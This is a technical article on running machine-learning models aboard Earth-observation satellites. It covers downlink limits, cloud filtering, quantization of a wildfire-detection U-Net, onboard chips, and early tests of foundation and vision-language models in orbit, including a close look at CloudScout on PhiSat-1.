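# Onboard machine learning for satellite imagery: downlink savings, faster response and verification

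## Why satellites collect more imagery than they can send down

Onboard machine learning for satellite imagery means running a trained model on an Earth-observation satellite's own computer, soon after the camera has taken the pictures. Most satellites instead photograph what their operators have scheduled, store the pictures and transmit them to the ground, where larger computers analyse them. Engineers call this a "bent pipe" because the satellite relays its data unchanged. Operators who move some of the analysis into orbit hope to save transmission by leaving out images that nobody needs, and to save time by sending a short message about a fire or flood ahead of the picture. Saving transmission matters because a modern camera can fill a satellite's memory much faster than the radio can empty it.

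### The path of one image

Landsat 9 is part of a series of land-imaging satellites that NASA and the United States Geological Survey (USGS) have run since 1972, and it works as a pair with Landsat 8. According to USGS's *Landsat Collections*, each of the two orbits the Earth every 99 minutes, or about 14 times a day, and returns to the same spot every 16 days. Their instruments record a continuous strip of ground, which USGS divides into scenes. A scene is one full acquisition, and a Landsat scene covers about 185 by 180 km. Image models take much smaller inputs, so software cuts each scene into tiles, square pieces often a few hundred pixels across.

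The instruments produce raw sensor readings, which have not yet been corrected for brightness (radiometric correction) or fitted to a map (geometric correction). The satellite compresses these readings and stores them on an onboard recorder until a pass, the few minutes when it is in view of a ground station. *Trabant* (2025), a paper on shared computing in orbit, explains that stations tend to be near the poles because a satellite in polar orbit passes there on every orbit, however far the Earth has turned beneath it. Even with a polar station, an image taken just after a pass has to wait about an hour and a half for the next one. An operator with eight evenly spaced passes a day has gaps of three hours.

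The second wait occurs when the recorder holds more data than the satellite can send down in one pass. The rest stays on board until a later pass. The European Space Agency (ESA) calls the continuous recording of one area a "data take", and a single data take can come down in several portions.

A good part of the delay comes after the image reaches the ground, while a processing centre corrects it. AmeriGEO's *Landsat Collection 2 Generation Timeline* (2021), published before Landsat 9 launched, listed planned availability times of four to six hours after acquisition for the satellite's corrected scenes (Level-1) and within three days for its maps of surface reflectance and temperature (Level-2). ESA reports that Landsat 8 scenes picked up directly by its own stations in Sweden and Italy are available within three hours of reception.

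Latency is the total time from taking an image to getting a usable result to someone who needs it. A three-day delay hardly matters for a map of farmland but makes the result useless for a wildfire. UN-SPIDER, the United Nations programme that helps disaster agencies use satellite data, says in *AI-Enabled Onboard Edge Computing for Satellite Intelligence in Disaster Management* that the conventional route takes hours or even days. Onboard analysis can remove much of the wait on the ground, and it shortens the queue if the result is small. It doesn't shorten the wait for a pass over a ground station unless the satellite has another way to send a message down.

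### The daily downlink budget

Engineers use the word downlink both for the radio or laser link from a satellite to the ground and for the data sent over it. How much a satellite can send in a day is a product of three numbers:

daily volume = link rate × contact time per pass × passes per day

A satellite that transmits at 200 Mbit/s for 480 seconds on each of 8 daily passes sends down 96,000 megabits per pass. At eight bits to the byte, that is 12 GB per pass and 96 GB a day, enough for about 74 scenes of 1.3 GB each. Landsat 9 captures around 750 images a day, and its first million Level-1 products came to a little over a billion megabytes, or about 1 GB each, according to USGS's *One Million Reasons to Celebrate Landsat 9* (2025). A satellite with Landsat 9's workload and this link would send down roughly a tenth of its images.

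The example falls somewhere in the middle of the range seen in practice. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026) gives tens to hundreds of megabits per second as typical, with a few minutes of visibility per pass. *Resource-efficient In-orbit Detection of Earth Objects* (2024) gives about 4.4 GB for a six-minute contact at 100 Mbit/s, and *Trabant* puts the usual range at hundreds of megabytes to a few gigabytes per pass. Large public missions send down far more. The formula gives an upper limit, because the antenna needs time to lock on, error-correcting codes take up part of the signal, and another satellite may have booked the same station.

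*Trabant* describes a hypothetical, very modest camera with frames 256 pixels wide, where each pixel covers 10 m of ground and takes one byte each for red, green and blue. The camera records a strip only 2.56 km wide, yet a full orbit produces about 3 GB of imagery, enough to use up a typical small-satellite downlink pass. By comparison, the European Sentinel-2 satellites record a strip 290 km wide in 13 spectral bands.

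A satellite keeps up, then, if the following holds:

sensor rate × share of the day spent recording ≤ compression ratio × link rate × share of the day in contact

*Toward a Near-Lossless Image Compression Strategy for the NASA/USGS Landsat Next Mission* (Eon, De Groot and colleagues, 2025) gives the Landsat ground network's capacity as roughly 384 Mbit/s for about 105 minutes of contact a day, or 7 percent of the day, which allows about 300 GB. Landsat Next, the planned successor as its designers described it in July 2025, would record up to 1.8 Gbit/s over the 30 percent of the Earth that is land or inland water, or nearly 6 TB a day. The existing link could carry about a twentieth of that. A faster link at 2.6 Gbit/s would carry about 2 TB, or a third, so the design also needed compression of almost 3 to 1. Landsat 8 and 9 compress their main instrument's data losslessly by about 1.5 to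 1, so Eon and colleagues turned to a method that allows small errors, held within the instrument's own noise.

### What three current missions send down

USGS receives about 1 TB of new Landsat data every day and processes it into about 3 TB of products, according to its *Landsat Project Statistics* (last updated March 2026). The 1 TB figure is roughly consistent with the downlink rate. If each of the two satellites has 105 minutes of contact per day at 384 Mbit/s, together they send about 600 GB, which becomes about 900 GB after decompression.

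Sentinel-2 is similar in size. Thales, which built the ground system, described one 12-minute download every 50 minutes, for a total of a terabyte a day from two satellites. eoPortal's *Copernicus Sentinel-2* gives the link rate as 560 Mbit/s, so a single download can carry about 50 GB, four times the pass in the worked example. A full day of such downloads could carry 1.4 TB, so the mission planned enough capacity for its data, with some margin.

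NISAR, a radar satellite that NASA and the Indian space agency ISRO launched in July 2025, sends more than either. *NASA ISRO Synthetic Aperture Radar Mission* (Rosen, 2026) reports about 287 terabits of raw data a week from the satellite's main radar, or about 5 TB a day. Before science operations began, NASA wrote that the satellite would send 80 TB to Earth daily, which would take a 7.4 Gbit/s link running day and night. The 80 TB is almost certainly the daily volume added to the archive, because NASA elsewhere projected "data generation" of nearly 85 TB a day, and ground processing turns each radar recording into several large image products. The 5 TB figure is therefore the better starting point for estimating how much onboard processing could save on the downlink.

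### How much of it is cloud

Much of the imagery recorded by visible and near-infrared cameras shows the tops of clouds, and the usual estimate is about two-thirds. *Kodan* (Denby, Chintalapudi and colleagues, 2023), a paper on software for filtering images in orbit, states that clouds obscure 67 percent of satellite images on average. It cites a study by Michael King and colleagues of global observations from MODIS, an instrument on NASA's Terra and Aqua satellites. JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) gives two-thirds as a maximum, stating that clouds get in the way "as much as two-thirds of the time".

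The MODIS figure measures how much of the planet, ocean included, lies under cloud, so it is a weaker guide to the share of cloudy images in a particular archive. A half-clear scene may still be worth having. Operators also try to avoid cloud, and USGS's *Landsat Acquisitions* lists historical cloud cover among the inputs to the daily Landsat schedule. Radar passes through cloud, so the figure doesn't apply to NISAR. Taken at face value, two-thirds would mean that about 25 of the 74 scenes in the worked example show the ground, which explains why cloud screening was an early candidate for onboard models.

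### The claim that only 2 percent arrives

Papers on onboard processing often state that the ground receives only about 2 percent of what satellites capture. *Earth+* (Du, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on compressing images against earlier ones, calls this a recent estimate on its first page and says a few pages later that a study shows it. It cites one source, *Kodan*. *Revisiting-Aware In-Orbit Edge Computing for Earth Observation* (Sun, Ni and colleagues, 2026) says "it has been proved", citing *Kodan* and an earlier paper on computing in orbit.

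*Kodan* estimates how much imagery a satellite can send down from simulation, not from measurements of received data. Denby and colleagues used a simulator that models orbits, cameras, radio links and ground stations. They gave it Landsat 8's orbit and the Landsat ground stations, but with a hyperspectral camera, which Landsat 8 does not carry. Such a camera records a great many narrow colour bands, and the simulated one had frames in the 10,000-pixel class. The paper counts nearly 3,600 observable frames a day, or about 250 per orbit. In the simulation, a single satellite sent down 5 frames per orbit, or 2 percent of those available. To reach 250 frames per orbit, a satellite has to record continuously, including over open ocean and on the night side.

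The result is quite different in a second simulation in the same paper, where a bent-pipe satellite delivers a little under 21 percent of the cloud-free frames from a full day of Landsat 8 imaging. The real Landsat 9 takes about 750 images a day, and 750 out of 3,600 is also 21 percent. The match may not be a coincidence, since Denby and colleagues checked their simulator against published Landsat figures. The other 79 percent are mostly scenes nobody requested. USGS schedules over 99 percent of day-lit land between 57°N and 57°S, and takes open-ocean and night scenes only on special request. Counting the unrequested scenes as lost data makes the shortage look much worse than it is.

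The share of collected data that reaches the ground varies between simulations. With ten ground stations, Sun and colleagues find that about 30 percent arrives, compared with the 2 percent in their introduction. *OrbitChain* (2025) modelled several large constellations and concluded that the ground could not handle everything the satellites captured, even assuming that onboard filtering had already removed half of the data. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the gap varies with the constellation. The 2 percent is best read as a result about one demanding camera on one existing network. It is a fair warning to anyone planning a hyperspectral mission with ordinary ground stations, but it should not be applied to satellites in general.

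Well-planned missions also face a shortage, but there it means that some images are never taken. USGS explains that whether Landsat collects a low-priority scene depends on the day's spare ground-station contact time and on recorder space. A satellite that could free up part of its downlink would have room for these images.

### What a satellite can do with a model's output

Precision and recall measure how accurately an onboard model detects its targets. Precision is the share of its detections that are right, and recall is the share of real targets that it detects. Suppose a satellite records 1,000 tiles of forest, 50 of which contain a fire. If the model flags 60 tiles and 45 of them contain a fire, its precision is 45 out of 60, or 75 percent, and its recall is 45 out of 50, or 90 percent. A more sensitive setting might flag 120 tiles, including 49 of the 50 that contain a fire, which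 raises recall to 98 percent but lowers precision to 41 percent.

Precision also depends on how rare the target is. If the same model, at its first setting, runs over 1,000 tiles with only 5 fires, it will still raise about 16 false alarms and find 4 or 5 fires, so its precision falls to about 22 percent. In papers on cloud screening, the target is often the cloud itself, so low precision means that the model has marked clear images as cloudy.

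The harm from such mistakes depends on which of four things the satellite does with the model's output. The mildest is to label each image with the result, such as an estimate of cloud cover, and transmit everything as before. This saves no downlink, but it helps people on the ground sort the images, and they can correct a wrong label because they have the picture.

The satellite can also select data, sending some images or tiles first and holding back or deleting others. eoPortal's *Onboard Data Processing* describes how ESA's PhiSat-1, launched in September 2020, selected data based on cloud cover. The savings in volume come from this selection, but a mistake can become permanent because nobody on the ground can check an image that the satellite has deleted.

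Alternatively, the satellite can send an alert, a short message giving the type, place and time of an event. A one-kilobyte alert is about a million times smaller than a 1.3 GB scene, so it never has to wait behind other data. An error can cause a false alarm or a missed fire, but if the image follows later, someone can still check it.

Finally, a satellite can choose what to photograph next. NASA's EO-1, launched in 2000, carried software that detected events in its images and scheduled follow-up pictures. In July 2025 JPL, the NASA laboratory that developed the method, tested a quicker version on a small commercial satellite called CogniSAT-6. The satellite tilted forward to photograph the ground about 500 km ahead, a model marked the clouds, and the planning software aimed the camera at the gaps between them, all within 90 seconds and with no human involved. If an output is wrong, the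 satellite misses an observation because it passes over the place once with its camera pointed elsewhere.

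## Fitting a neural network onto a satellite's computer

Before a satellite can drop a cloudy image or send a fire alert, its computer has to run a model that recognises cloud or fire. Engineers train such models on servers with plenty of power and memory, usually on images that a ground centre has already corrected. The satellite starts from raw data and has a small fraction of the server's power. *A Generic On-Board AI Processing Chain for Earth Observation* (Foulon, Ramos Medina and colleagues, 2026) covers most of the steps needed to move a model from the server to the satellite, using one that marks the pixels where a wildfire is burning. The team, from the satellite builder Thales Alenia Space and two French partners, ran everything on laboratory hardware, so their figures don't establish how the chain would behave in orbit.

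### From a scene to a map of fires

The first step is to correct the raw images. The detectors in a camera respond a little differently to the same light, which leaves stripes in the image, and each colour band records a given spot at a slightly different moment, so the bands don't line up. An operator can repeat part of the ground centre's correction on board, which takes some computing time, or give the model uncorrected images, though it may then do worse. Foulon and colleagues trained and tested their model on Sentinel-2 images that ground software had already corrected, so a mission that adopted it would need to either correct images on board first or retrain the model on raw data.

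A program called the tiler cuts each scene into tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, because a whole scene rarely fits into memory. *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities* (Capogrosso and Magno, 2026) puts the working memory of a typical computer on a small CubeSat (a satellite built from 10 cm cubes) at 16 to 64 MB, while a Landsat scene takes up 1.3 GB. Tiling may split a ship between two tiles. Overlapping the tiles helps, but an overlap of half a tile in both directions almost quadruples their number. Foulon and colleagues overlapped their tiles by half when they built their dataset, and ran the speed tests on strips of six tiles laid side by side.

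Overlap can also make test results misleading, because a model trained on one tile has already processed part of any tile that overlaps it. Foulon and colleagues avoided this by assigning each of the 90 scenes entirely to training, validation or testing. That left 1,174 test tiles from scenes the model had never processed.

Each of Sentinel-2's 13 spectral bands adds to the data the chip must read. In a trial on a small training set, the model found 87 percent of the fire pixels when it used all 13 bands and only 20 percent when it used blue, green and red. With blue and two shortwave-infrared bands, in which burning ground shines strongly, it found 91 percent. This result partly reflects how the team made its reference masks, using a method that also relies on the shortwave-infrared signal. The team was still able to cut the input from 13 channels to 3.

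The network is a small U-Net, a standard design that shrinks the image to pick out broad features and then restores it to full size. It has about 150,000 weights and needs 9.4 billion arithmetic operations per tile. It scores each pixel from 0 to 1, and software marks the pixel as fire if its score passes a threshold such as 0.5. A program called the mosaicer then joins the tile results into one mask for the scene. When the same chain runs a ship detector, the mosaicer converts each ship's position from tile coordinates to scene coordinates.

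The finished mask needs one bit per pixel, while the uncompressed image needs 208 (13 bands of 16 bits each). A satellite that sent only masks would send less than half a percent of the uncompressed data, but people on the ground would have no image to check the masks against.

### Eight-bit numbers and the choice of scaling

Servers store a network's weights and intermediate results as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Many satellite chips work fastest with 8-bit integers, and the AI accelerator on the board that Foulon and colleagues used runs the model in 8-bit arithmetic. Quantization is the conversion from the long format to the short one. It cuts the memory for the weights to a quarter, but each number can then take only 256 values. Capogrosso and Magno give the usual formula:

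r = S × (q − Z)

Here r is the original value, q is an integer from −128 to 127, S is the step size, and Z, the zero point, is the integer that represents 0. To choose S and Z, engineers run sample images through the network and record the smallest and largest values that appear, a procedure called calibration.

Suppose the values in one layer run from −1.0 to 4.1. The range is 5.1 wide and 256 integers have 255 steps between them, so S = 5.1 / 255 = 0.02. The lowest value, −1.0, becomes −128, so Z is −78. Dividing 1.375 by 0.02 gives 68.75, which rounds to 69, and adding −78 gives −9. Converting back gives 0.02 × (−9 + 78) = 1.38, an error of 0.005. No value within the range can be off by more than half a step, or 0.01.

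Suppose one calibration image contains an extreme value of 50. The range is ten times as wide, so each step grows to 0.2. The values 0.32 and 0.46, which were seven steps apart before, both round to 0.4, so the network can't distinguish them. Engineers can keep the small steps by clipping everything above 4.1, but then 5 and 50 both become 4.1.

Input scaling, which converts the camera's 16-bit pixel values into numbers the network can use, determines how much performance the network loses in quantization. Foulon and colleagues trained the wildfire model with several scaling methods and compared the F1 scores before and after quantization. F1 combines precision and recall (twice their product, divided by their sum).

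| Input scaling | F1, floating point | F1, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.42 | 82.32 |
| Divide by 128 | 91.45 | 86.07 |
| Divide by 65,535 | 95.10 | 94.68 |
| Centre each band on its average | 92.08 | 0.21 |
| Clip the darkest and brightest 1%, rescale to −1 to 1 | 83.28 | 81.50 |
| Clip the darkest and brightest 5%, rescale to −1 to 1 | 79.77 | 77.86 |

Dividing each pixel value by 65,535, the largest number that 16 bits can hold, works best. Every input then falls between 0 and 1, and the computer needs no statistics about the image. Clipping by percentile takes time because the computer must count all the pixel values in each tile.

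Centring each band ranks second out of six options in floating point, but the same model's performance collapses once it is quantized, so floating-point tests alone would have missed the problem. Foulon and colleagues do not trace the cause. A likely explanation is that fire pixels lie far above the average in the infrared bands, so a single step size for the whole input either clips them or is too coarse for everything else. The poor results for percentile clipping in floating point are consistent with this, because much of the fire is in the brightest 1 percent of pixels.

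With the best scaling, quantization lowers the F1 score only slightly, from 95.10 for the floating-point model on a server to 94.68 for the quantized model on the same server and 94.65 on the board. The number of missed fire pixels, however, increases by more than 40 percent. Recall falls from 98.11 to 97.28 percent, so the board misses 272 of every 10,000 fire pixels, compared with 189 on the server. Most of the additional misses may be at the edges of large fires, where nobody would notice them. They matter more if they belong to small new fires, but a pixel-level score can't distinguish the two cases.

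### Time spent outside the network

The accelerator took 73 milliseconds to process a batch of six tiles. The complete job took 461 milliseconds, because preparing the input on an ordinary processor took 133 and converting the output into fire scores there took 256. Most of the work to speed up the chain therefore went into code outside the network.

Foulon and colleagues replaced the arithmetic with lookup tables. A 16-bit pixel can take only about 65,000 values, so the program can compute the scaled, quantized result for each value in advance and store them all in 64 KB. An 8-bit output has only 256 possible values, so its table is even smaller. Preparation time dropped to 31 milliseconds and output conversion to 2.4 milliseconds. The whole batch took 109 milliseconds, and the predictions did not change. At that speed the board processes about 58 million pixels a second, so a Landsat scene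 of about 37 million pixels, at 30 m per pixel, would take roughly two-thirds of a second.

The chain ran far more slowly under an orchestrator, software that schedules several programs and shares the hardware among them. A satellite that runs fire, ship and cloud models for different customers needs such software, and it also needs to stop a fault in one program from spreading to the others. The orchestrator, ORCHIDE, runs each step in its own small virtual machine. A six-tile strip that had taken 0.11 seconds took 78 seconds in virtual machines without ORCHIDE and 190 seconds with it. With ten strips in progress at once, the average fell to 56 seconds per strip.

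At the fastest of these rates, a Landsat scene would take about five and a half minutes to process, but the satellite records a new one in less than half a minute. The test bench exaggerates the problem, because the processing ran on a separate computer that reached the accelerator over a network, and the team had rewritten the tiler and mosaicer in another programming language without optimizing them. Starting the virtual machines also took a lot of time, and Foulon and colleagues name it as one of the next things to fix. Even so, a quoted inference time is a poor guide to how long an image waits for its result.

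### Power, heat and uplink

The board that Foulon and colleagues used draws about 30 W on average and peaks at around 40 W during inference. They consider the power used for inference low because it adds at most 6 W to what the board already draws. The 30 W average is the problem for a small satellite. Capogrosso and Magno put the average power budget of a small CubeSat's computer at 2 to 8 W. Over a 99-minute orbit, that is 3 to 13 watt-hours, while a 30 W board running continuously would use about 50. An operator would have to switch the board on for a few minutes at a time or fly a larger satellite.

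Most of the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. In a vacuum there is no air to carry the heat away, so the hardware has to conduct it to a surface that radiates it into space. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions*, ran a model on the computers of two satellites in low orbit. On one, the temperature inside the computer's housing rose from 45 °C to 55 °C in 48 seconds, and the satellite then cut the power. The satellite also cuts power when its batteries run low or a radio needs the electricity. Restarts after faults, some caused by radiation, also interrupt the work, in the worst cases about once a minute.

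The uplink limits how often an operator can change the model. Capogrosso and Magno give 256 kbit/s as the fast option for radio links to small satellites, available for about ten minutes at a time and only a few times a day. At that speed, which is a generous assumption for the uplink, the wildfire U-Net at one byte per weight (about 150 KB) would take 5 seconds to send. CloudScout, the cloud detector on ESA's PhiSat-1, is 2.1 MB and would take about a minute. A 1.2 GB model would need more than ten hours of transmission, which is over 60 passes, or about two weeks at four passes a day.

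### Chips that run the models

Most onboard machine learning runs on vision processors, FPGAs or embedded GPUs. Vision processors are small, low-power chips designed for image calculations, and the best-known example in orbit is the Intel Myriad 2 on PhiSat-1. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. AMD's Versal, on the VCK190 board in the wildfire tests, combines such circuits with ordinary processors and a unit for neural networks. Embedded GPUs are compact versions of the graphics chips in data centres. Both satellites that Huang and colleagues used carry one, a version of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin.

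Capogrosso and Magno also tested a much smaller alternative, the STM32N6, a microcontroller with 4.2 MB of memory and a built-in neural accelerator. The chip has not flown in space. They quantized four image classifiers after removing the least important parts of three of them; the fourth was already designed for very small devices. On one set of land-cover images, EfficientNet's working memory fell from 16.79 MB to 0.12 MB and its accuracy dropped by 1.3 percentage points, while MobileNetV3 lost 6.2 points for a similar memory saving.

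*First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (Du, Del Prete and colleagues, 2025) reports the remaining measurement, made on a Myriad 2 in a ground copy of a flight instrument.

| Chip | Model | Time | Power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM32N6 (microcontroller) | Small image classifiers | 0.003 to 0.03 s per image | About 0.2 W | Capogrosso and Magno |
| Myriad 2 (vision processor) | CloudScout, cloud detection | 0.325 s per inference | 1.8 W | Capogrosso and Magno |
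| Myriad 2 (vision processor) | Compressed foundation model | 5.35 s per tile | 6.4 W average | Du, Del Prete and colleagues |
| Versal VCK190 (FPGA-based) | Wildfire U-Net | 0.018 s per tile | 30 W average | Foulon and colleagues |
| Jetson Orin (embedded GPU) | Qwen3-VL, 2 billion weights | About 22 s per frame | Not given | Huang and colleagues |

The table can't be used to rank the chips, because no two rows use the same model on the same images. Much of the difference between rows comes from the choice of model. The Myriad 2, for example, took 16 times as long with the foundation model as with CloudScout.

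Energy per image (time multiplied by power) is a fairer basis for comparison. CloudScout on the Myriad 2 and the U-Net on the Versal both use a little over half a joule per tile, although the Versal is 18 times as fast and its tiles are larger. A fast board that draws more power can therefore use as little energy as a slow one if it switches off when it finishes. The foundation model on the Myriad 2 uses about 34 joules, roughly 60 times as much as CloudScout or the U-Net.

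Builders of larger satellites are moving towards more powerful processors. Huang and colleagues mention Starcloud-1, which carries an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. On 1 December, NVIDIA (2026) described an expanded computing platform for orbit. On small satellites, the practical limit for onboard computing is still a few watts.

### A foundation model on the International Space Station

The wildfire U-Net does one task, and every new task needs another network with its own training data. A geospatial foundation model is meant to avoid this. Researchers first train one large network on many unlabelled satellite images, for example by hiding parts of each image and having the network fill them in. They then keep that network fixed and attach a small "head" for each task, such as marking cloud or flood water. A head needs far fewer labelled examples than a complete network, and an operator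 adding a task has to upload only the head.

The drawback of foundation models is their size. Prithvi-EO-2.0 has 300 million weights and takes up 1.2 GB. Du, Del Prete and colleagues reduced it to 73 MB by distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a large "teacher". The teacher describes each patch of an image with a list of 1,024 numbers, and the student uses 256. Most of the weights are in square tables whose sides grow in proportion to the length of that list, so cutting the list to a quarter makes the tables about 16 times smaller. The researchers hid 75 percent of each image from the student and trained it to match the picture the teacher produced from the complete image. On cloud detection the small model came within one percentage point of the original, and its error in estimating the mass of vegetation was within 3 percent of the original's.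 Uploading 73 MB would take about 40 minutes, or four passes, at the uplink rate assumed earlier.

Du, Del Prete and colleagues tested the model on a ground copy of the HyperScout-2 camera carried by the Australian satellite Kanyini, because a fault on the satellite in mid-2025 had cut off contact with the camera. Processing a single recording of 88 tiles took about nine minutes, 630 MB of memory and one watt-hour. They converted the weights to 16-bit numbers, as the Myriad 2 chip requires, which changed no accuracy measure by more than 0.21 points.

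The researchers tested the model in orbit on IMAGIN-e, a computer that Thales Alenia Space and Microsoft placed on the outside of the International Space Station in 2024. It has an ordinary processor and no AI accelerator. In the first runs, the model used the processor so heavily that the computer neared its temperature limit and shut itself down, which had not happened in the laboratory. After the researchers reduced the number of processor cores in use, all later runs finished, and their accuracy exactly matched the results on the ground.

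However, the researchers ran the model on a prepared set of cloud and flood scenes uploaded from the ground, because a power fault had disabled the station's hyperspectral camera. The test shows that a compressed foundation model computes the same answers in orbit as in the laboratory, and that laboratory tests had underestimated the heat. It does not show how the model handles new images from a working camera. This matters because the same model labelled only 40 percent of cloud tiles correctly on Kanyini's images before the researchers retrained its head.

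### When a new task is a new prompt

A vision-language model takes an image and a written instruction and replies in text, so an operator can ask it for a new kind of object without further training. JPL and the satellite operator Loft Orbital tried this on 16 April 2026 aboard YAM-9, which had reached orbit on 28 November 2025 (Loft Orbital, *YAM-9*, 2025). Their software, described in *NAVI-Orbital* (2026), runs Google's Gemma 3 on the satellite. Fernholz (2026), in *A satellite just learned to find things on its own*, calls the test the first reported use of a vision-language model in orbit and notes that Google built Gemma 3 for edge applications, which run on a device instead of in a data centre.

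The software categorises each image and describes its contents and how the features relate to each other. Operators can then ask follow-up questions in plain English. One component coordinates the work, another analyses the images and a third handles the questions. Gemma 3 received uncorrected images from YAM-9 and had not been adapted to the camera.

Most of the evidence comes from tests on the ground. The model correctly classified 88.16 percent of 7,960 images from AID, a public collection of aerial pictures, into categories such as beach, farmland or residential area. These images are clean and may have been in Gemma 3's training data. The developers also ran the system on a flatsat, a working copy of the satellite's electronics on a test bench. By 1 July it had handled two live captures in orbit, according to ScienceAlert's *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's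 Seeing* (2026). Even if the model described both correctly, its true accuracy could be as low as 22 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Loft Orbital (2026) announced an agreement in June to host further demonstrations of JPL's software, so more flights should follow. Similarly, Nevo's *Payload Operation using On-Board Vision Language Model* (2026) describes how the satellite company ImageSat International put a compact vision-language model on the payload processor of a very-high-resolution satellite.

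Huang and colleagues tested such a model in regular use, running 50 requests over 72 hours on two satellites with Qwen3-VL, which has two billion weights. The satellites forced 91 shutdowns, which interrupted 41 of the 50 requests at least once. A vision-language model keeps its intermediate results in memory that empties when the power goes, so it normally has to start again after each shutdown. Huang and colleagues saved those results to permanent storage at intervals and resumed from the last saved point, and all 50 requests finished. In a separate run without saved points, the model had still not finished reading its input after three periods of power. Saving the results adds less than 5 percent to the running time, but a three-minute session still covers only about eight frames.

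Prompts make it faster to change what a satellite looks for. Previously, according to NAVI-Orbital's developers, a new target meant writing command sequences, revalidating the onboard software and uploading new program files. With NAVI-Orbital, the operator edits the prompt and sends it. A 1 KB prompt takes less than a second to send even over a slow 9.6 kbit/s link, and someone with no training in satellite commands can write it.

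The old procedure was slow partly because it included a test. A new prompt changes what the satellite reports without changing its software, so an operator may be tempted to skip the validation that a new program would have received. However, *Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision-Language Models via Prompting for On-Orbit Spacecraft Inspection* (2026) examined models whose weights stay fixed after launch and found that the phrasing of the prompt materially affected how well they located parts of a spacecraft in images. The effect may be larger or smaller for images of the Earth. The developers of NAVI-Orbital have not tested hostile prompts and present their work only as proof of feasibility.

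Prompts also cannot supply what the model never learned. An operator who needs that has to upload a new task head or retrain the model on board. *Flight Demonstration of On Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT* (2026) describes retraining a cloud detector on board a small satellite. Gemma 3 was built for ordinary colour pictures, and Foulon and colleagues' U-Net found only a fifth of the fire pixels from visible light alone. An operator could recolour the infrared bands to look like a normal picture, but would need to measure how well a general-purpose model performs on such images before relying on it for fire alerts.

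## Dropping cloudy images before transmission

Discarding cloudy images is the simplest job for an onboard model. The model estimates how much of an image is cloud, and if the estimate exceeds a threshold such as 70 percent, the satellite deletes the image or moves it to the back of the transmission queue. Some models classify the whole image as cloudy or not. Others label each pixel or small patch (segmentation), and software adds up the cloudy area.

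### How much a cloud filter can save

Suppose a satellite takes 1,000 images a day and 600 of them are cloudy. Its model catches 90 percent of the cloudy images and wrongly rejects 1 percent of the clear ones. The satellite drops 540 cloudy images and 4 good ones, 544 in all. It sends the other 456, of which 396 are clear and 60 are cloudy images that the model missed. The general formula is:

share dropped = c × r + (1 − c) × f

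Here c is the cloudy share of the images, r is the share of cloudy images that the filter drops, and f is the share of clear images that it drops. A perfect filter has r = 1 and f = 0, so the share it drops is exactly c. In the example, it drops 600 images and the satellite still has to send 400. A filter can drop more than 600 only by dropping clear images.

If the satellite is short of downlink, filtering lets it send more clear images. The satellite in the first worked example could send about 74 scenes a day. If it sent 74 of these 1,000 images without checking them, about 30 would be clear, compared with about 64 with the model and all 74 with a perfect filter. A filter can multiply the number of clear images by at most 1/(1 − c), which is 2.5 here and 3 if two-thirds of the images are cloudy, so a mission that records ten times as much as it can send needs other savings too.

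The filter is also less useful to operators who already schedule around cloud forecasts. If only 200 of the 1,000 images are cloudy, the same model drops 180 of them and loses 8 good ones. It then loses one good image for every 22 or so cloudy ones it drops, compared with one for every 135 before.

### CloudScout on PhiSat-1

PhiSat-1 (also written Φ-sat-1) carried the first neural network to detect clouds in orbit. The network, CloudScout, labelled images from the HyperScout-2 camera as cloudy or not cloudy. *CloudScout* (Giuffrida, Diana and colleagues, 2020) lists three requirements for the network. It could take up at most 5 MB, so that engineers could replace it over the uplink. It had to label at least 85 percent of images correctly, even with difficult scenes such as cloud over ice or salt lakes. False positives, which are usable images that the satellite labels cloudy and discards,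 could not exceed 1.2 percent.

Each image was a tile of about 30 by 30 km and counted as cloudy if clouds covered at least 70 percent of it. This rule discards a tile with 71 percent cloud, including its roughly 260 km² of clear land, but sends a tile with 69 percent cloud to the ground in full.

HyperScout-2 had never flown, so the team had no images from it to train on. Instead, they altered 21,546 Sentinel-2 images to resemble the new camera's by converting reflectance (the share of sunlight that the ground reflects) to radiance (the light that reaches the sensor) and reducing the resolution to 60 m per pixel. They kept three of the 13 bands because the software for the Myriad 2 chip supported only three. They added a noisy copy of every image, for a total of 43,092. Sinergise supplied the images and labelled the clouds with its own detection algorithm, so CloudScout learned to reproduce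 that algorithm's labels.

Most of the images were almost entirely cloudy or almost entirely clear, which left few examples near the threshold, so Giuffrida and colleagues trained the network twice. In the first round, they counted any image with at least 30 percent cloud as cloudy, to teach the network what clouds look like. In the second, they raised the threshold to 70 percent and adjusted only the final layers, which make the decision. They also protected clear images by doubling the training penalty for calling one cloudy. They chose the F2 score because they wanted false positives to count for more, but the formula they print gives missed clouds four times the weight of false positives.

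The published result was 92 percent accuracy with 1 percent false positives. The full breakdown, in percent of all images, was:

| | Network says cloudy | Network says clear |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy image | 32.5 | 6.8 |
| Clear image | 1.0 | 59.7 |

The 1 percent is therefore a share of all images, both cloudy and clear. Since 60.7 percent of the images were clear, the network rejected about 1.7 percent of the clear ones. *Efficient FPGA-accelerated Convolutional Neural Networks for Cloud Detection on CubeSats* (2025) gives CloudScout's "false positive rate" as 1 percent, but that term normally means the share of clear images wrongly rejected. The network caught 83 percent of the cloudy images. Out of 1,000 images, 600 of them cloudy, it would drop 496 cloudy images and lose 7 clear ones.

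A limit on wrongly rejected images becomes looser where clouds are common if it is set as a share of all images. If 900 of 1,000 images are cloudy, a network could reject 12 of the 100 clear ones and still meet the 1.2 percent requirement.

The 92 percent figure is probably a little too high as an estimate for new images. The paper's abstract describes it as a test result, but in the results section it covers all 43,092 images, including the 62 percent used to train the network. The team also split the images at random, apparently without keeping each one with its noisy copy, so the network may have trained on near-duplicates of some test images.

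Much less is public about how CloudScout performed in orbit. According to Intel, which made the chip, the satellite at first kept every image after its launch in September 2020 and recorded the network's decisions so that people could check them. Intel reported that the team expected to save about 30 percent of bandwidth by discarding cloudy images. This forecast is close to the 33.5 percent of images that CloudScout rejected on the ground, but Intel doesn't explain where it comes from.

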